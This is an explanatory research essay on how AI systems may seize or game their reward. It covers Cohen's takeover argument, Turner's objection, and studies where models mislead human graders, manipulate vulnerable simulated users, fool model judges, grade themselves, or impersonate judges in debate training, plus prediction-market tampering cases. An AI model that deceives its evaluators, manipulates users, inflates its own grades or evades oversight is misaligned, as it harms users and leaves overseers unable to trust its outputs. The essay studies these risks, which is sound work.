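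The reward for the bank's oracle is similarly ambiguous. It might depend on what happens to the company, what the news site reports, or what number is written to the disk. If nothing has gone wrong so far, all three have matched on every past question.

One of the Hear This Idea interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding up sheets of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then suppose that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen said he would like people to study whether enough such complications could make an agent ignore the camera hypothesis altogether.

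### Six assumptions

In a follow-up essay, Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes through the assumptions behind the result and asks when each might fail. In plain terms, with some examples from the interview, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about unfamiliar surroundings at least as well as a person. If it plays a series of new video games, fifty rounds each, it can only do well by using the early rounds to find out what earns points.
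2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly. It wouldn't bother with a test if it cared about only five more rewards and thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, to break this assumption.
3. The agent has no strong built-in bias toward the box hypothesis. A chess program probably does have one, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about planet Earth, a computer, and a memory cell that records who won.
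4. Experiments that separate the hypotheses are possible and cheap. This may fail for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up much of the time it cares about.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that we can't rule out in theory, including enough power to secure its reward. Cohen's exception is a system that works in a sealed room with its operator.
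6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The game here is a contest with humanity over resources.

The conclusion about human survival depends on all six assumptions. The conclusion that an oracle would fake a notice on a news site requires much less, because the last two assumptions can be replaced by a weaker one, that the oracle can reach the site before anyone stops it.

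Cohen's essay also gives deliberately optimistic probabilities for these failures. He allows a 40 percent chance that the assumption of rational exploration fails for at least 40 percent of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 30 percent chance that the assumption of cheap experiments fails for at least 30 percent of them. Safety would require every such agent to break at least one assumption, and he gives that only a 10 percent chance. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show which assumptions he considers least secure.

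The assumption about bias is more plausible for some kinds of oracle than for others. An oracle that forecasts bankruptcies already has to model courts, websites and computers, so it needs little more to model its own scorer. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents on pretrained models of the world. A language model is a pretrained model of this kind even if it answers only algebra questions, because its training text covers graders and answer keys. But it may never apply that information to its own reward.

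It is harder to assume that an oracle can experiment with little loss of score. An oracle whose episode covers one question gains nothing by sacrificing its score on that question to learn something useful for the next. Cohen's essay also accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment. However, in the Hear This Idea interview he notes that a short-sighted agent may still learn from all its past episodes. If an earlier answer happened to sway the scorer, the oracle could use the same method on a later question, even though it never planned the experiment.

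Cohen agreed in the same interview that an oracle might manipulate its operator into rewarding false statements. He called this bad, "but not a disaster", as long as the oracle has no interest in what happens after the operator leaves. That condition may ease worries about extinction, but the bank would still get a worthless forecast.

### What might hold an oracle back

The premise that nothing deters the oracle is probably the easiest to doubt. Cohen told Hear This Idea that his argument would probably fail for agents that can't take over the world, because people would shut them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. This agrees with the calculation for a hundred questions. Deterrence should therefore work best on an oracle that plans far enough ahead to avoid discovery but can't stop people from responding once they discover what it has done. But such an oracle might behave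 well only until it could prevent a response.

Developers can also penalize a system for straying from what a person would do. Cohen's essay says this penalty works very well for systems below human level, but predicts that it will become much less useful once systems generally surpass people.

A rough calculation shows that the size of the penalty can determine whether tampering stays rare or becomes the model's usual answer. With a common form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one answer against another by e^(g/β), where g is the difference in score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model would give a tampering answer once in a million times, and that answer scores 0.25 more than the alternatives, then β = 0.05 raises its odds about 148-fold, to roughly 1 in 7,000. With β = 0.01, the odds rise about 72-billion-fold, and the model gives almost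 no other answer.

Cohen describes a related weakness in the interview. A model that imitates people gives a small probability to actions no person would take, because it can't rule them out. If designers then select hard enough for reward, they may end up selecting from those actions.

Other AI systems could also keep watch. Cohen expects this to fail because the overseers would also want to secure their own rewards, so a more advanced agent could offer to secure rewards for all of them. But his argument depends on the overseers planning for the long term. A grader that makes one judgment at a time and gains nothing from later events has no reason to accept the offer.

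### Whether trained systems pursue their score

The argument assumes that a system chooses answers for their expected score. An oracle that plans is built to do this, but most language models are not, and training may not lead a model to pursue high scores.

Turner (2022) makes this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training on reward should not be expected to produce a reward optimizer by default. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded. In his example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. An oracle of this kind would prefer a forged record and full marks to an accurate forecast that the scorer marks down.

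One of the Hear This Idea interviewers used dogs to explain the idea. Most people picture a trainer who gives a dog treats until it wants treats. The alternative is a trainer who breeds from the best performer in a litter of ten, without any of the dogs ever learning that they were being selected.

A note that Turner added in 2023 limits his argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These adjust a system's behavior directly from the rewards of the actions it tried, without a model that predicts the consequences of other actions. In REINFORCE, one of the methods he names, the system samples an answer y, receives a reward R(y), and shifts its settings in the direction

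R(y) × ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability it gave to that answer. A large reward makes the answer more likely next time. An answer that the system never tried doesn't appear in the calculation, however well it would have scored.

This matters a great deal for rare forms of tampering. If an oracle would fake a notice in one answer out of a million, the chance that it does so at least once over 100,000 training questions is about 10 percent. If it never fakes a notice during training, it is never rewarded for doing so.

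The objection is weaker for common forms of tampering. If one answer in a thousand involved tampering, the same training run would contain about a hundred examples, and every extra point they earned would make further tampering more likely. The oracle wouldn't need to understand why. Under Turner's definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without containing any explicit representation of reward. The premise requires only that the oracle's answers follow the score when a high-scoring answer isn't a good one.

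A system might also tamper with its scorer without having practiced. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen considers the comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left most of them with other aims. He replies that evolution selects only on what really happens, and hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training method with a model of the world could also test a policy on imagined cases. This is a good reply for systems that have such a model, but Turner excludes those systems from the claim in his note.

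In his more direct reply, Cohen returns to the video games, where an agent that keeps meeting new games has to treat the score as evidence about its task and then act to raise it. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would also try it elsewhere and find that it works. He answers the comparison with people, who mostly don't pursue the chemical rewards in their own brains, by saying that people have innate drives they didn't learn from reward.

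The video-game argument is persuasive for agents that see their score while they work, such as a coding model that runs the tests and tries again. It is much less persuasive for the bank's oracle, which gives its forecast in December and learns nothing about the score before the episode ends. Even in the video game, an agent that uses the score as a guide to the task won't necessarily prefer forging the score to finishing the task.

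Evidence from recent models doesn't settle the matter. Some models have mentioned their graders during training and, rarely, rewritten their own reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers most reported reward hacking benign and says that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective. It also argues that, once systems are capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. If this is right, today's mild cases are poor evidence about much stronger systems. But the warning is about systems that pursue such an objective, and Turner disputes that AI systems do so.

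A system that learns by trial and error can more easily learn to influence its scorer if each small step toward doing so is rewarded. Overwriting a stored score brings no reward until the whole sequence of commands is right, although a model that already writes good code has much less left to learn. Flattery can be learned gradually, because some answers are always a little more flattering than others, and a judge who slightly prefers them will reward each small increase.

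## The judge as target: human graders and model graders

Training rewards flattery, or anything else a judge prefers, whether or not it deserves a good grade. It therefore rewards correctness only as far as the judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Why training favors convincing answers

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this as a formula. They treat a human judge as somebody who cares about certain features of what the system does. For an answer, these might be accuracy and good sources. Let r_i be how much the judge values feature i, λ_i the extent to which the answer really has it, and ε_i the extent to which the judge believes it does. Then

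real value of the answer = Σ λ_i r_i

grade the judge gives = Σ ε_i r_i.

Even a judge with excellent values gives an inaccurate grade when its beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré mention a 2017 experiment in which designers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

The arithmetic is simpler when a judge just accepts or rejects. Suppose a share a of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate is

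a × t + (1 − a) × f.

If a model is right 20 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, the judge accepts 74 percent of the model's answers. If the model became right about everything, that figure would rise to 90 percent. If the model became no more accurate but made all its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept, the figure would rise to 98 percent. When a judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, training doesn't reward correctness.

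### Blind spots, false information and changed judges

A system can exploit a judge's mistakes in three ways, and only some of them amount to seizing the scorer.

A question-answering system games the judge when it exploits a blind spot the judge already had, such as a bias toward long answers or a tendency not to check arithmetic.

The AI system can give the judge false information about the case at hand, as with the invented court filing. This is seizure if the false information raises the grade and the judge couldn't reasonably have been expected to catch it.

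The system can also change how the judge grades later answers, by winning misplaced trust or shifting the judge's standards. When this is tampering, it becomes seizure only if those later grades count toward the same episode's score.

Most experiments measure only how often a judge accepts wrong answers. We have to examine the content of those answers to tell why the judge accepted them.

### Human judges in 2024

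In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came from a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate human ratings. They used one reward model built for this task and one built from general ratings of chatbots.

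Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage and earned more when they were right. In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program that a model had written, and they could run their own tests.

| Set-up | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
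|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the increase wasn't due to laziness.

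Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model made up figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". With more time, the evaluator could have checked the passage for those figures, so whether this was gaming or input tampering partly depends on the time limit.

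*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, weakens this evidence considerably. It reports that in the passage experiments the reward models never saw the passage, and the answering model saw only the start of it, which left about 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models couldn't recognize a correct answer and the answering model usually couldn't find one, so training could improve little besides persuasion.

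Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model with room for it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model did barely better than chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't test the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either.

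The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But the judge used in that training had almost no access to the truth, so the results provide little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people.

The same three critics accept that training on *user* feedback has produced misleading behavior in commercial systems. Carroll had also co-led an experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had started with ordinary safety training.

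Their scenarios happen to include all three ways of exploiting a judge. In one, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and gave good ratings to a chatbot that provided it. The chatbot learned to encourage them, exploiting a preference they already had. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This is input tampering, since the user rated the chatbot on false information they couldn't check.

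In another scenario, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Because these later ratings counted toward its reward, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. It was changing its judges before they gave those ratings. Williams and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic.

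When only 2 percent of the simulated users responded to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background cues and treated everyone else properly. This is the most worrying result for anyone who checks models by sampling, because a sample can easily miss the few users affected. Filtering the training conversations with a judge model helped somewhat, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

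### What people have shown since

Newer experiments give a better idea of how easily a current chatbot can convince people of something false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, all with known answers. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answers were always right for some people and always wrong for others.

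When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right model 38 percent. Arguing for the truth was an advantage only when people were very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

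This matters for the bank because a judge who grades the oracle's reasons in December doesn't learn until January whether the company failed. Until then, the judge is in the same position as the people who got no feedback.

The experiment also tested whether earlier answers change how people treat later ones. With feedback, an assistant that had been right every time shifted people's confidence more on the final question than one that had been right half the time. The assistant with the perfect record remained persuasive even when its final claim was false. People trusted it from the beginning, though, and trust fell only when they saw mistakes. The bank wants its oracle to earn trust through correct answers, so a good record isn't tampering, even if it makes a later falsehood more dangerous.

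*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a large study in which the factors that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive approach was a prompt that encouraged GPT-4.5 to use information. In one experiment, 56 percent of its claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 70 percent without it.

In both of these newer studies, researchers instructed models to persuade people. They measured a large weakness that training on human approval could exploit, but not how often training exploits it.

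### Model judges

Experiments with model judges are cheaper than those with human graders, and researchers can run the whole training process while checking the answers against a key the judge never sees. Zhou (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A model wrote answers, judged them, and then learned to prefer the kind it had accepted. The share of accepted answers rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose slightly and acceptance did not inflate, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

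Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem. When the model was allowed to reason, it was right about 84 percent of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. This gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong. The strongest current models rarely fail at school mathematics, but they do fail at harder work, where developers also most often lack an answer key.

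Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a study from October 2026, used judges that were separate from the model in training and never changed. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in twelve combinations. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly it leaned toward "yes", the higher the reward. These are some of the results after 150 steps of training, on problems that the models had not trained on:

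| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy in those combinations did not improve by more than 4 points at any stage. The wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. This is gaming, because the judge had everything it needed to do the sum.

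Poor learning could also have come from a poor training recipe, so Wang ran a control with the correct labels as the reward. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller model improved by 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the judge caused the larger model's lack of progress, but perhaps not the smaller one's. Weak judges do seem to have caused the smaller model's collapse, however, since it ended at 32 percent with correct labels and at 2 and 9 percent with the two weakest judges.

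Wang mainly asked whether judges fail because they are weak or because they are weak relative to the model they judge. The answer matters to developers who plan to supervise each new model with an older one. Wang measured how well each judge could initially tell correct answers from wrong ones, then how much its false acceptances rose during training, as a share of the most they could have risen. More skilled judges were fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap between judge and model was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. But with only twelve combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its model, so the experiment hardly covers the most worrying case, in which the judge is clearly less capable than the system it grades.

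Size was also a poor predictor across model families. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 37, 67 and 85 percent of that remaining room against the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

Adding more judges may not help much. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree unanimously, they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. Wang found less overlap between judges, since mistakes that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, though mistakes that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled it. This fits the idea that weak judges have their own flaws, while better judges share the more general flaw of accepting a solution because it is well written.

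A change in procedure made a bigger difference. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2 percent. A judge that actually commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how often it accepts wrong answers. This works when the judge can solve the problem and there is a definite answer to compare. The bank's page of reasons has no single correct version, and if the judge could write the page itself, the oracle would be unnecessary.

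Model graders can also have blind spots that no human would share. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026) describes an attack that trained a language model to get high scores from a reward model, but scrambled the language model's words before scoring, so that the reward model received only nonsense. The language model received only the scores. Against a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, the nonsense averaged 43.8 points, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. All 800 nonsense samples scored higher than the corresponding GPT-5 answer.

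Random nonsense scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't give nonsense high scores in general. It grades normal answers well but has rare weak points that a persistent search can find. Exploiting them is also gaming, since the reward model stays the same. It is less of a practical threat than a plausible wrong sum, because an ordinary language model would be unlikely to produce such text and any reader would notice it.

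*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) provides some evidence that the wrong answers a judge rewards can stay confined to the training questions. In that study, they formed as the model saw the same questions again. On new questions, a lenient judge did no more harm than random grading errors. The judge's leniency did affect how often the models declined to answer. Wang, by contrast, found a collapse on new problems with weak judges, so the result probably depends on the task and the training method.

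### Models that grade themselves

A system that grades its own answers doesn't need to persuade anyone. Africa and Ting prove that it does best by always awarding itself full marks, provided full marks are always available and honest work earns less on average. If honest work earns at most r on a scale from 0 to 1, awarding itself full marks gains at least 1 − r every time, regardless of how heavily the system weights future rewards.

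One experiment used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each on arithmetic, movie reviews and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward. In the control condition, the model didn't grade itself.

On summaries, a Llama model whose own grade was its reward soon gave itself about 0.95, while its real quality score stayed at about 0.05. In the control, the real score was about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded real quality by about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on movie reviews. Some of the gap on summaries was overconfidence, because it was still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. The rest came from letting the model set its own reward. The designers wanted an honest grade but let the model write any number, so this counts as a very simple form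 of taking control of the scorer.

The other model, Mistral, also inflated its own grades, but it kept doing the task, with an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied a method in which a model ranks its own answers and learns to prefer the ones it ranks higher. Because the same model answers and judges, each update also changes the judge. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the model's judgments agreed with those of an outside grader, GPT-5.

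When agreement started at about 85 percent, three rounds of training improved answer quality on a safety task from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. When some of the model's judgments were deliberately corrupted, quality fell by 13 points with agreement at about 72 percent, and to 11.6 percent with agreement at 17 percent.

A control experiment repeated the training with a frozen copy of the judge to measure how much of this harm came from the judge changing. The first round was the same in both versions. After that round, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one in the runs that started with 72 percent agreement. In the runs that started with 17 percent agreement, it fell by another 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage therefore came from the judge getting worse rather than from its original mistakes.

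This is an unusually clear case of a system changing its judge for later answers, but it isn't strategic. The training updates changed the judge as a side effect, without any answer having to persuade it. This counts as seizing the scorer only if the system gains score from the change. For a developer, though, losing a reliable judge is just as serious when nobody planned it.

Outsiders can also cause such a collapse. Zhu and colleagues added short, misleading introductions to the training questions, which reduced one model's answer quality from 88.6 to 32.1 percent. Their proposed defense blocks the part of each update that would most affect the model's judging.

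### Debate as a reply

If a judge overlooks mistakes, another system could point them out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge and each gains when the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026).

One debater, Alice, writes a solution. The other, Bob, reads it and writes a short critique. A weaker model, which is not updated during training, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, so six votes give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same language model plays both debaters under different prompts and learns from both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

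In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob is there to make Alice's reward more accurate. He is even allowed to lie, as long as the effect is that Alice learns to answer correctly.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising during training, while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

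Impersonation goes further than a wrong sum in a fluent solution because it can mislead the judge about who has checked the answer. If the judge mistakes Alice's text for an independent verdict and adopts it without checking the mathematics, Alice has in effect replaced the grading rule for that answer. Apart from self-grading, this is the clearest case of seizing the scorer in these experiments with model judges.

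With Bob, Alice's solutions late in training didn't show these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's leveled off instead of falling. Her best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent with the correct answers as the reward. Debate closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers, but that is only about 2 percentage points. The steadier accuracy is more useful than this gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

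Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge then failed faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for much of the loss. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy because correct answers earned higher rewards.

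### When either debater can win over the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew long, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a debater will hack the judge unless designers restrict the players.

Bob's advantage can do as much harm as Alice's. Alice learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge alone accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 85 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 10 points. A good critic might change these figures to 90 and 30 percent, a difference of 60 points, which gives Alice a much stronger reason to be right. A critic who can persuade the judge to reject almost anything might change them to 5 and 2 percent, a difference of 3 points, which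 gives her less reason to be right than she had with no critic.

Even with the word limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic error. With the weakened judge, he mostly bluffed, and he made up quotations from her solution. An invented quotation is only gaming if the judge can check the solution and see that the quotation isn't there. This distinction didn't help Alice much, because the weakened judge rarely caught Bob.

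Confident objections also sway other model judges. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how readily language models change an answer when somebody disputes it. Casually confident objections were the most persuasive and succeeded 84.5 percent of the time. Models gave way to them only 17.1 percentage points more often when the original answer was wrong than when it was right.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the problem lay with the judge. They trained Bob on the correct answers to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this accurately. But he made only slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. More capable debaters wouldn't fix this by themselves.

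The benefit also depends on the set-up. Neither a critic that didn't train alongside Alice nor a version that allowed draws did better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which Alice's accuracy improved, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton's team notes that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems from the start, and thinks this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning.

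Two debaters could also work together against the judge. The rewards discourage this, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that systems that already have their own aims might collude anyway, and they recommend debate for training systems that don't yet have such aims. They also suspect that systems trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

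The researchers could see all of this because they worked in mathematics, where they could compare every verdict with the correct answer. The bank's page of reasons has no answer key, so it would be much harder to notice that a debater had won over the judge.

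## The resolution procedure as target: outcomes, sources and answer keys

The bank's forecast is scored against an answer key in January, whereas its page of reasons has no answer key. An oracle can raise its score at this stage only by influencing what the resolution procedure records.

### The outcome and the record

Write o for the oracle's output, F for what really happens, and f for what the procedure records, with 1 meaning a filing and 0 meaning none. The squared-error score is

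−(f − o)².

The true outcome F doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the score only by affecting f.

The resolution procedure affects forecasts even when nobody tampers with it. Suppose the true chance that a company files is 30 percent, but the procedure misses one real filing in ten and wrongly records a filing for 2 percent of the companies that didn't file. The chance of a recorded filing is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 28.4 percent, and forecasting that number gives the best expected score. An oracle that has learned the procedure's error rates will include them in its forecast.

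Bankrupting the company and planting a false notice earn the same score if they produce the same record, so an oracle that optimizes only for its score will choose whichever is easier and safer. For a large company, planting a false notice is probably much easier. For a thinly traded share, moving the real price may be easier than corrupting the exchange's data.

A resolution procedure has several parts that somebody could attack:

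| Part | Example from the bank | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | What counts as "filing for bankruptcy" | Argue that a restructuring abroad counts |
| Named source | The news site | Plant a false notice |
| Sensor | GPS trackers, if the bank asks how many trucks are running | Move or shield the trackers |
| Reporter | The clerk or journalist who describes what happened | Bribe or threaten them |
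| Dispute vote | A panel that settles contested cases | Buy or control enough votes |
| Answer key | The stored outcomes of past questions | Read or rewrite them |

### What bettors do under a similar incentive

Prediction markets provide evidence about most of these parts. Traders buy claims that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a written resolution procedure determines which outcome is recorded. Someone who holds "yes" claims profits from a "yes" record whether or not the event took place. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe a simple attack in which the attacker waits until the true outcome is clear, buys claims on the other outcome while they trade near zero, and then manipulates the settlement.

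A bettor who buys a claim for 1 cent and overturns the record gains 99 cents. Bettors therefore gain most by overturning near-certainties, while an oracle gains most on even bets.

Vague wording in a question gives more power to whoever interprets it later, and it can cause disputes even when nobody tampers with anything. In December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the prediction market Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this made it "live", so the question went to a vote (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025). A $345 million market on peace with Iran led to a similar dispute in June 2026, because its rules required a "permanent" peace and an interim agreement might not qualify (Dina, *Polymarket's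 $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026).

**Sensors.** On 15 April 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an odd jump in temperature. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous Polymarket trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit that day. The trader had paid about half a cent per dollar of payout, a price that implied the event was very unlikely. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the jump, and that the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one.

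The French weather service inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system, a spokesperson confirmed (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) mentions successful bets on two temperature spikes that month. Weather watchers and traders suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer, but the authorities were still investigating in late April. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, which leaves the same weakness of relying on a single sensor. Comparing readings from several nearby stations would have exposed the spikes.

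**Reporters.** On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had bet "no" tried to get the report changed. They emailed Fabian to ask for a correction, and somebody circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree to one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. Finally, a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian's life and said the report would cost the bettors $900,000.

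Fabian kept his report unchanged and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats had scared him enough to at least consider revising it. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

The bettors did all of this through messages that a language model could have written, although a boxed oracle would need someone to deliver them.

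**Votes.** In March 2025, Polymarket had a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's "yes" probability rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March without any official agreement. Polymarket settles such questions through a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond and anyone can challenge the proposal. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote on challenged proposals. Somebody proposed "yes" too early, somebody else challenged it, and the vote settled on "yes".

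Many users suspected that one large token holder had swung the vote, though the voters may have misread the question. But Liu and colleagues point out that such a system has no independent check on a manipulated vote, because the winning vote defines the correct outcome. UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt vote would reduce the value of the voters' tokens, but that loss isn't tied to how much an attacker could win on a particular market. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) also reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

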